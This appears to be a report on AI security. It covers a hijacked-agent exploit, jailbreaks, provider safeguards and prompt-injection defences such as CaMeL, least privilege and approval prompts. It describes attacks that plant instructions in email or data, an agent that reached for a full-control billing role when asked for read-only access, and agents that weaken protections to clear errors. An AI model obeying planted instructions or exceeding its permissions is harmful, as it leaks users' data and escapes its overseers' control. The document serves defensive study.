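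In the demonstration, the builder connected the victim's apps to a new agent and turned off the approvals for Outlook. It then published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes. No new permission screen appeared, because the victim had authorised the apps earlier. On each run, the agent checked the victim's inbox for tasks from the attacker, carried them out and emailed back the results.

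The flaw had two causes. One was an old kind of web vulnerability, in which a site acts on a request without checking that the logged-in user meant to make it. Web developers know how to prevent this. The other cause was that the text describing an agent's job could also switch off the approvals meant to restrain the agent. This saves non-specialists from having to find the right setting, but it also lets anyone who controls the description remove those safeguards.

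Zenity Labs reported the flaw on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) first made the flaw public on July 23, when the attack no longer worked.

### Company data in unapproved services

An employee can expose data without installing anything. Suppose someone at an insurance company pastes a customer's complaint into a personal chatbot account and asks for a polite reply. The complaint includes the customer's name and medical history. Several copies may now exist outside the company:

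- The employee's chat history holds the complaint, and the employee still has it after changing jobs.
- The AI provider may keep its own logs, for example to investigate misuse. Deleting the chat doesn't necessarily delete these at once, and an employer with no account or contract has little say in how long they last.
- If the employee shares the conversation through a link, other people who get the link may be able to read the complaint. Search engines may also find it if the page is public.
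- Depending on the account's terms and settings, the provider may use the conversation to train later models. A company can't recall a document from a trained model as it could from a supplier's filing system.

Training on the complaint is probably the least urgent of these risks, because a model rarely repeats one particular document, while a thief who gets the employee's password can read the whole complaint.

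Privacy settings may also protect less than their names suggest. Pogorelec explains that OpenClaw's incognito mode keeps a conversation out of the normal transcript and the agent's automatic memory. But the model's provider still receives every message, the agent's tools can still save files, and whoever operates the installation can watch the conversation live.

In Check Point's data from corporate networks, about one prompt in 28 (3.6%) carried a high risk of exposing sensitive data in March and April 2026. The average employee wrote 78 prompts over those two months, about 2.8 of them high-risk. In January and February, the average was 69 prompts, of which 3.2%, or about 2.2, were high-risk. The number of high-risk prompts per employee therefore rose by more than a quarter, although Check Point calls the rate stable.

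Check Point, which sells security products, decided which prompts counted as high risk, and nobody traced what happened to the data afterwards, so the figures don't show how many of these prompts led to leaks. The figures also combine approved and unapproved tools, though a contract might be safe in an AI service that the company's lawyers have vetted but a serious problem in a personal account.

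Surveys of companies that have had a breach also would not establish whether unapproved AI makes breaches more expensive. A company can report only the unapproved AI that it has discovered. If companies with a lot of it also had more expensive breaches, generally weak security might have caused both.

### Bans or approved tools

An employer can forbid outside AI tools or provide an approved one. A ban is easy to announce and works on people who follow rules, but others may switch to a phone or home computer, where the employer can't see what they do. An approved tool gives people less reason to hide their AI use, but it also encourages them to put more data into AI.

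The better choice depends on how employees respond. Suppose they currently send 100 sensitive prompts a month through personal accounts, and a ban stops 70 of them. An approved tool moves 90 to a company account and leaves 10 in personal ones. (All these figures are invented.) If r is the risk of a prompt in the company account relative to one in a personal account, the approved tool is safer when:

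10 + 90r < 30, or r < 0.22

The company account must therefore carry less than about a fifth of the risk per prompt. That threshold rises to 0.44 if the ban stops only 50 prompts, and falls to 0.11 if the approved tool is so popular that sensitive prompts in the company account double to 180.

Check Point's figures can't supply these numbers because they don't compare companies that ban AI with companies that provide it. An employer could estimate some of them from its own network traffic, but would miss AI use on personal phones, which people may switch to under a ban.

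For chatbots, an approved service will often meet the threshold, because the employer can negotiate how long the provider keeps data and whether the provider trains on that data. The case for a ban is stronger for agents like OpenClaw, which can expose a whole computer as well as the text a user pastes. Steinberger advises companies to turn on sandboxing and to use separate agents and credentials for people who don't fully trust one another. A company with specialists can follow that advice and offer employees a safer version. The clinic owner would have to do this alone, so the tool's default settings matter more for the clinic than any policy.

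## What AI companies do to prevent misuse

An employer's rules bind only its own staff. A company that hosts a model receives every customer's requests, including attackers', and can apply controls to all of them. A request usually meets these controls in the following order:

| Control | What the company can check | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account and identity checks | Name, payment details, sometimes an identity document | The person's intentions, and anyone using a stolen account |
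| Training the model to refuse | The request and the conversation so far | Whether the user is telling the truth |
| Classifiers | Requests and answers as they pass | Harmful work split into innocent-looking pieces |
| Investigation and bans | Patterns across weeks and accounts | Whatever the attacker does elsewhere |

### Identity checks

In 2025, the trade publication Biometric Update reported that OpenAI screened new sign-ups against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists. This can stop a listed person who gives their real name, but not someone who uses stolen API keys, like the hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign with them.

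An AI provider may know little about its customers. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two versions of a model it had released three days earlier: Claude Fable 5, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The public got Fable 5 back after 19 days.

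### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train their models to decline harmful requests. Many also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and can block them.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for help with breaking into systems, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, completed 1.5% with all safeguards on and 2.0% without the outer safeguards, such as classifiers, so the model's training alone stopped nearly all of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95%. The published examples are plainly worded, however, and classifiers matter more when someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards.

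Anthropic designed Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block ransomware, malware and other work that mostly helps attackers. The classifiers also block penetration testing and the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), although security professionals do both every day. Debugging and fixing known flaws should get through. The classifiers often block tasks that fall between these groups, such as scanning public systems, to leave a "safety margin".

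The margin is expensive because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 security requests are harmful. A classifier with a narrow margin catches 90 of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, or 999 legitimate requests. Widening the margin catches 99 but wrongly blocks 10%, or 9,990. Each additional harmful request stopped costs about 1,000 legitimate ones. (These figures are invented, and Anthropic doesn't publish its own error rates in this form.)

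The cyber classifiers don't cover scams that involve no malware, although separate safeguards cover some of the activities outside their scope.

### Investigation, bans and shared intelligence

An attacker might ask for a network scanner one day and a program to sort passwords the next. Neither request would necessarily look alarming on its own, but an investigator who reviews the whole account may recognise an intrusion, as Anthropic did with many of the 832 accounts described earlier.

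Banning accounts for misuse depends on keeping records of what customers do. Bans also tend to come late, when the attacker may already have the code. A banned user can open another account, steal one, or switch to a different company's model.

When AI companies share intelligence about misuse, it is harder for people who misuse one company's model to move to another's. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to give it threat reports before publication. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

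### The same request from an owner and a burglar

Suppose somebody asks a model to test a clinic's booking server for weaknesses and prove that it can get in. The request might come from the clinic's owner, who has read about exposed apps, or from a thief who wants to steal the patient list. A good answer would be the same for both. The model can't establish from the text who is asking or what authority they have, because a thief can also claim to own the server.

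If the model refuses both, the owner can't get a test from it, while the burglar can use ARTEX instead. A partial solution is to help only with tasks that favour the owner, such as reviewing the booking page's code, which a burglar usually doesn't have. Anthropic's public models will review the code, but a review can't show everything that an attack on the live server would.

### Verified access

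Anthropic and OpenAI try to establish in advance who is authorized by vetting people, and then relax the safeguards for those who pass. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October 2026, and OpenAI's guide to its equivalent, Daybreak.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Individuals and organisations | Identity check, or a business check for organisations |
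| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit writing | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Testing systems such as power grids | Organisations, with up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Defensive work, including malware analysis and incident response | Adults and organisations | Identity check, plus a hardware security key for individuals |
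| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised testing, with specialised models | Organisations | Review of the organisation and its planned use |

The tiers differ sharply in how many attacks they block. Todd reports Anthropic's own test on simulated multi-stage attacks in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same as with no safeguards.

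A self-employed penetration tester can prove who they are and still not get help with penetration testing, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic takes individual applications for the tier that covers it. OpenAI's lower tier doesn't relax the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic requires a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof to have been registered for at least a year and to have two certified testers, which rules out a new one-person business.

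The program also has drawbacks for those who do qualify. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications in two weeks but is taking longer because of high demand. Firms need separate approval before they use the relaxed safeguards for clients. Anthropic also keeps records of participants' use unless it has granted an exemption, and those records might describe security holes in a network that nobody has fixed yet.

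Some people are turned down for no clear reason. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher describes passing the identity check but still being turned down, and support staff couldn't escalate the case. Anthropic had verified the same person instantly. This is one person's account, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

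Vetting also can't guarantee good behaviour. Both companies rely largely on applicants' assurances that they have permission to test each target. A thief could take over a verified account, which is one reason for the hardware keys. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

The clinic owner isn't a security professional, so neither scheme is meant for them. Their realistic options are to have an ordinary model review the code or to hire a tester.

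### Project Glasswing

Companies can also release a new model in stages, giving it to defenders first so that they can fix software flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. The model found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It also found one in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that could have made a fake bank website look genuine.

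About 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software received it first, under a programme called Project Glasswing. After a month they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which make their code public and are often maintained by volunteers.

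Fixing the flaws has gone much more slowly, at least in open-source software:

| Source of the count | Found or reported | Known to be fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, May 2026: serious open-source flaws | 530 reported to maintainers | 75 |
| Survey of some Glasswing partners, April to July 2026 | At least 129,000 verified flaws | Fewer than half of those surveyed gave a figure |
| Anthropic's public records, November 2026: flaws of all severities | 37,966 found, of which 5,276 were listed as separate, valid flaws | 217 |

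Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to its public list but marked only 15 more as fixed. The November figures come from an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, as described in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

The count of fixes is probably too low, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. But Anthropic also admits that fixes are delayed because people have to check each finding, write to the maintainers and design a repair. Some maintainers also asked the company to slow down. Companies that own the code can move faster. Mozilla fixed all 271 of the Firefox flaws mentioned earlier, and business customers using an ordinary Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

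The quality of the reports is also in dispute. By May, outside firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the apparently serious open-source findings and confirmed 90.6% as real. By November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. Anthropic was by then sending unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them, which may explain some of the difference, but Poireault doesn't say whether Stenberg's reports had been verified.

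Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withheld details of its findings and expected people to trust it. Anthropic's reason was that publishing a flaw before users have the fix helps attackers, and the industry's usual practice is to wait 90 days. That reason was good in May but is weaker now for the earliest findings, and Anthropic could have published fuller totals all along.

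Anthropic has since widened access. In June it added about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers, in more than 15 countries, according to *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organisations* (Tarre, 2026). In October it merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program and moved existing members to Specialized Access. Independent bug hunters who have a passport and a paid plan can now apply to use a Mythos model for defensive work.

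Other customers can get the model's results without being able to give it instructions. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), a security product can run Mythos in the background and return only a suggested patch or an alert. This prevents a customer from asking for an exploit, but a patch shows where the flaw was, and attackers can sometimes use it to work out an exploit.

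OpenAI also delayed GPT-6 Astra in August after the model reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

### How well the safeguards hold

AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, but some safeguards have become much harder to defeat. For certain kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. The improvement doesn't apply to every model or every kind of request.

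A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to bypass won't stop a determined group, but it gives the company more time to notice the attempts. It works better against novices, unless somebody publishes the method. Anthropic's draft severity scale therefore scores how easily attackers could obtain a jailbreak and how much skill they need to use it. The other two scores cover how many tasks the jailbreak works on and how much it lets attackers do beyond what their existing tools allow.

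The jailbreak behind the June suspension shows why that last score matters. Amazon researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. When Anthropic repeated the work, weaker models found the same flaws. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. Every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration code. These results suggest the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, although Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion.

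Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often. At the end of June, it reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. It thinks making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

### Why open-weight models escape these controls

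Almost none of these controls apply to a downloaded model, because the user needs no account and can remove the filters and refusals. Testing a model before publishing it is the developer's last chance to intervene.

Provider safeguards can therefore keep a capability from attackers only until open models catch up with closed ones. Using outside data, AISI estimated the overall gap at four to eight months in late 2025. Its mid-2026 estimate for cyber tasks was four to seven months. If those gaps hold, counting from April 2026, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's hacking ability between August and December. The gap is an average, and an unusually large advance could take longer to match. Even so, the head start that Glasswing gave defenders may be nearly over, and thousands of the flaws it reported are still not marked as fixed.

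Open weights also help many of the people verified access excludes. A self-employed tester can use an open model without applying to anyone. A hospital can analyse an attack without sending patient data to an AI company, and no government order can switch the model off halfway through. Researchers can study the parameters directly, which hosted models don't allow. They can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas companies eventually withdraw hosted models.

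The risk of publishing a model depends mostly on what attackers can already download. One more model at the level of those that ARTEX's users already run adds little danger, and defenders benefit from having another option. The first open model to match Mythos Preview would be riskier, because it would give the same abilities to people whom Anthropic and OpenAI would refuse, and nobody could withdraw it if the harm was greater than expected. Delaying such a release by a few months would slow researchers somewhat, but it would help defenders only if maintainers used the time to fix the flaws they already know about.

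## Designing agents and app builders to limit harm

AI companies' misuse controls target customers with bad intentions. They do little to protect the clinic owner, whose requests are honest but whose assistant may read an email containing malicious instructions. Nobody can guarantee that a model will always ignore such instructions, so the software around the model has to limit the harm when it follows them.

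Some defences make a hijack less likely. Developers train models to ignore instructions in outside content, and filters remove suspicious text before the model reads it. Other defences limit what a hijacked model can do by restricting its permissions or keeping it away from valuable data.

Training and filters have improved a lot. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test, commissioned by Anthropic, in which Trajectory Labs tried 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5 with an extra automated check running, while 19% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and no such check. But repeating one attack ten times provides little information about other attacks. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. Trajectory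 Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and a real attacker could tune them against the current one.

Permissions and isolation limit harm even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

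### Least privilege, sandboxing and short-lived credentials

Suppose a hostile email has taken control of the clinic's assistant and told it to forward the patient list.

Under least privilege, the software gives the assistant only the data and tools the current task needs. The owner asked for a summary of today's messages, so the assistant can read those messages and nothing else. The forwarding fails because the assistant has neither the patient list nor a tool for sending mail. If the owner later wants a reply, the software can let the assistant save a draft. Agents sometimes try to get more access than they need. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account, but the automated check stopped it.

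A sandbox is an isolated environment from which a program can reach only the files and sites on an approved list. If the assistant opens an attachment containing malicious code, the code can't read the rest of the owner's disk or contact the attacker. But the sandbox won't stop the assistant from forwarding emails if it is allowed to send mail. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that a sandbox also takes upkeep, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

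Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. A stolen password works until somebody changes it, while a stolen credential that expires after 15 minutes soon becomes useless. A hijacked assistant needs only seconds, however, so a tighter version ties each permission to a single action. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, give the example of an agent that emails an invoice to an approver:

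1. The agent sees a short summary of the invoice and a reference number, but not the invoice itself.
2. It proposes an email, and a separate policy program approves that exact request, including the recipient.
3. Another program, the only one that can send mail, checks that the request still matches the approval and that the approval is recent and unused. It then fetches the invoice and sends it.

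If a hijacked agent changes the recipient after step 2, the email doesn't go out. Ma and Schmid tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. With GPT-4o mini, an old and weak model, the attack success rate fell from 31% to 0.6%. The share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 70% to 61%. SecureClaw can't detect when an action that its rules allow isn't what the user wanted.

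### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, splits the agent's work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism. Suppose the clinic owner asks the assistant to send Thursday's appointments to a stand-in doctor, whose address is in the staffing agency's last email.

1. A planning model reads only the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the agency's email, finds the address, fetches Thursday's appointments and sends them.
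2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It stores the email under a name such as "message", and the planning model never sees the contents.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. If the email also contains an order to delete the calendar, nothing happens, because the program has no such step.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything worked out from the email inherits the email's label.
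5. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks the labels against a set of rules. The appointments are for clinic staff only and the address came from an outside email, so a rule might block the message.

The first three steps prevent an attacker from adding an action, but not from corrupting the data an action uses. The labels are meant to catch corrupted data. Without them, an email forged to look like the agency's could supply the attacker's address, and the program would send the appointments there.

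### Results with and without CaMeL

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on newer models. They adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and defence, with no label rules. The last column shows results for their own extension, which also protects messages between agents.

| Model | Attacks that succeed with no CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With the extension |
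| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL had little left to block on the two newest models, though Flash Lite's low rate probably reflects limited ability, since it completed only 28% of harmless tasks. But these attacks come from a fixed set, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model. CaMeL has the advantage that its guarantee against added actions holds however cleverly an attack is worded.

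However, CaMeL makes agents less useful. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, it reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, though by only 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any data, so it can't add a step when a search turns up something unexpected. Stronger models are better at planning for such cases.

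Label rules reduce task completion more. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 67% of harmless tasks without the rules and 37.5% with them. One of 240 attacks succeeded without the rules, and none of 231 succeeded with them. With only 16 tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way, but other systems show similar drops. *SPA* (2026), a related defence, cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero, while task completion fell from 53% to 29%.

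The one successful attack came from a request to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose any tool.

Garby and colleagues built a successor, Randori, whose planning model can decide in advance to trust a particular piece of outside data. It completed 75% of the tasks with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs across three models. Both involved a request to pay whatever bill was in a file, which the attacker had replaced with a false one. Labels didn't prevent this because they only mark the bill as coming from outside and can't be used to check whether the clinic owes the money.

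### Where CaMeL's protection stops

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its guarantee can fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a team of three agents to send a summary of some applicants on Slack. The coordinating agent did not obey the instruction, but it copied the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's words and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. The extension in the table prevents this by passing instructions and data separately.

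CaMeL is also hard to use with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planning model has to prepare for pages it can't see. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted it for these agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* and kept up to 57% of leading models' performance. Their programs contain many branches, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice and lead the agent to a malicious site without adding a step to the program.

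Secrets can also leak despite the labels. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich at the start, then removes the mark if their balance is low. If the balance is high, the removal step never runs, so CaMeL doesn't label the mark as secret. A later step can then send an email that depends on the mark, which reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues found this flaw in CaMeL's interpreter and proved mathematically that their own interpreter doesn't have it.

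Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program runs. Their software maps every path the program could take and tests each against rules such as "never message a recipient whose address came from outside". If a path breaks a rule, the software returns it to the planning model, which can then write a better program. This avoids stopping halfway through a task, with some emails sent and others not.

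The assistant's maker would still have to supply the rules, because the clinic owner knows that patient records are private but can't turn that into conditions on labels.

### The Rule of Two

CaMeL takes considerable engineering, but developers can check a design against Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) without writing any code. Under the rule, an agent should do at most two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy content, access private data or sensitive systems, and make changes or communicate externally. An agent that needs to do all three should have human supervision or another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers harmful changes, such as deleting messages.

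Meta works through the options for an email assistant. At the clinic, they would have these drawbacks:

| What the assistant gives up | How it would work | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrustworthy content | It reads mail only from approved senders | It misses new patients, and an attacker could take over an approved sender's account |
| Private data | It works in an account with no patient information | It can't answer questions about appointments |
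| Free communication | It writes only to approved recipients, or after the owner checks the draft | The owner has to read every draft carefully |

The rule applies to one session at a time, which is a weakness for assistants with long-term memory. A false memory planted in a session without private data could take effect in a later session that has private data.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and recommend building narrower ones. An assistant that could only send the clinic's opening hours, directions or a booking link would be a much less impressive product, but it could read hostile emails without leaking a patient's record.

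### Do people read approval prompts?

Meta suggests human approval when an agent needs all three abilities, but warns that people may confirm blindly. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. However, most of the commands are probably safe, and the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that they don't read the prompts.

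Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with its automated check. Even so, real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers for prompts to be a strong safeguard.

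The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic made the check the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

Prompts can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, people had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt was uninformative, such as a request to run a setup script that didn't show what the script would do.

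Most of this evidence comes from people who write software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never".

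People who wrote rules had the weakest protection. They blocked about 40% of the overreach, 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action and 14.5 less than the automated review. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved most of the actions they were asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

The people who approved each action blocked about 60%, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks were different, but the frequency of bad actions may also help explain the gap. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary use.

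An alternative is to ask users to approve only actions that can't be undone. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether an action could be undone and whether it matched what they wanted. A mail assistant could archive messages and save drafts freely, but ask before sending. Its maker could also make more actions reversible by holding outgoing mail for ten minutes and keeping deleted mail for a month. But data can't be taken back once a stranger has it, and in EchoLeak the data left when the software loaded an image, an action few designers would think to ask users about. Fewer prompts might keep people more alert, though Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on.

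*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses labels to check whether an action would break a rule, and asks for the user's approval only if it would. The agent can also ask the user to trust a source instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, for example, the user can approve the email once. Together with better planning, this reduced interruptions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier label-based agent. However, a user who carelessly approves an email with a hidden eleventh job approves that job too.

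### Secure defaults in app builders

The clinic's booking page has a different weakness. Its access rules may be wrong from the day it goes live, and the owner never sees a prompt about them. A secure default is a safe setting that applies unless somebody deliberately changes it, so it protects people who don't know the setting exists.

An app builder can keep each new app private until its maker publishes it, and show the maker who will be able to see it. This would protect internal dashboards like those RedAccess found, but the clinic's booking page has to be public, so each table in its database also needs protection.

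Supabase (2026), the database service behind many of these apps, used to make every new table in an app's main area reachable through its online interface automatically. The company says this was convenient when a person reviewed each change, but AI agents now create tables with nobody checking. On May 30, 2026, it began making new tables in new projects unreachable until somebody grants access. It scheduled the same change to existing projects for October 30, but tables that already existed would keep their old permissions.

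The new default provides only half of the protection. As Supabase's *Securing your API* explains, a grant determines who can reach a table, while row-level rules determine which rows they can see. If an agent builds the clinic's page without a grant, the page fails with an error message that includes the command to fix it. An agent that runs the command could open the table to every visitor, and without a row-level rule those visitors would see every patient's data. Deng and colleagues found that agents sometimes clear an error by weakening a protection. A safer default would create the row-level rule along with the table. Supabase does switch on row-level security for tables that people create in its dashboard. But agents often work through commands, and Snap's *Hardening the Data API*, a guide to a cloud service that uses Supabase, warns that anyone who creates tables with database commands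 has to switch it on themselves.

Secret keys should stay on a server. For example, a clinic's page can send the server a request for a text reminder, and the server adds the key and contacts the messaging company. A visitor who inspects the page then won't find the key. An app builder can enforce this by blocking the publication of any page that contains a secret key.

A scan before release can catch flaws that the default settings miss, if it tests whether the access rules work. Lovable's 2025 scanner checked only that a row-level security rule existed. For a clinic's booking app, a better scan would log in as a made-up patient and try to read another patient's appointment.

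Supabase's announcement gives no figures on whether exposure has fallen. Comparing Palmer's 10% in 2025 with RedAccess's count in 2026 can't show whether it has, because Palmer and RedAccess looked for different flaws in different sets of apps. Repeating Palmer's scan on projects from just before and just after May 30 would be a fair test.

### Who should bear the cost

Secure defaults in app builders inconvenience users relatively little. The clinic's page takes slightly longer to build, and patients never notice. But strict limits on agents can stop them from doing a large share of the tasks people bought them for.

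Benchmarks somewhat overstate how much protection reduces an agent's usefulness. Kolluri and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually compare a protected agent that can never ask for help with an unprotected one whose actions all go through. In practice, the protected agent could ask its owner about the blocked steps, but the protection would then depend on the owner's judgement, which the prompt experiments suggest is often poor.

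The owner may also have the wrong incentive. Suppose each completed task is worth $2 to the clinic, and label rules cut completed tasks from 67 to 38 per 100, a loss of $58. (All the figures in this example except the completion rates are invented.) If an attack would do $20,000 of damage, the rules are worth having when they lower the chance of an attack by at least 0.29 percentage points per 100 tasks. But if the clinic bears only $2,000 of that damage and its patients bear the rest, the owner saves money by switching the rules off unless they lower the chance by more than 2.9 points. Between those two thresholds, even an owner who understood the risk perfectly would have a financial reason to remove a protection that is worthwhile overall.

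Suppliers often make whoever builds the app responsible for its security. Snap tells its users, "Your application's security is your responsibility as a developer". That is reasonable for a professional who can read the access rules, but not for the clinic owner, who published an app without being able to read them. The company that makes the tool can test its defaults on thousands of apps and fix a mistake once for everyone, so it is better placed to take on most of the responsibility.

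The best objection is that people avoid tools that get in their way. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts turned off. If a strict assistant refuses too much, the clinic owner may switch to one with no protections. Makers can reduce that risk by setting absolute limits on only a few actions. Claude Code's automated check is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave the mode that uses the check or run the command personally. A mail assistant could likewise always refuse to send the full patient list, leaving the owner to send it from an ordinary mail program.

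## How defenders of networks respond

An attacker's agents don't have the limits built into a mail assistant, so the people who run the target network have to stop those agents.

Most of the measures that work predate generative AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that none exploited a new weakness. The NCSC thinks good ordinary security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it can't cover intrusions that nobody noticed.

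### Which measure stops which step

| Step of the intrusion | Measure | Why it works | What it doesn't stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a way in | Closing management ports, the connections administrators use to control a device remotely | Nobody can guess a password on a login page they can't reach | Attacks on pages that have to be public |
| Logging in with a guessed or stolen password | A second login factor | The password is not enough | Theft of API keys and login tokens |
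| Exploiting a known flaw | Prompt patching | The flaw is gone | Attacks on flaws that have no patch yet |
| Moving to other machines | Separated networks | The first machine can't connect to the valuable ones | Movement between systems that have to be connected |
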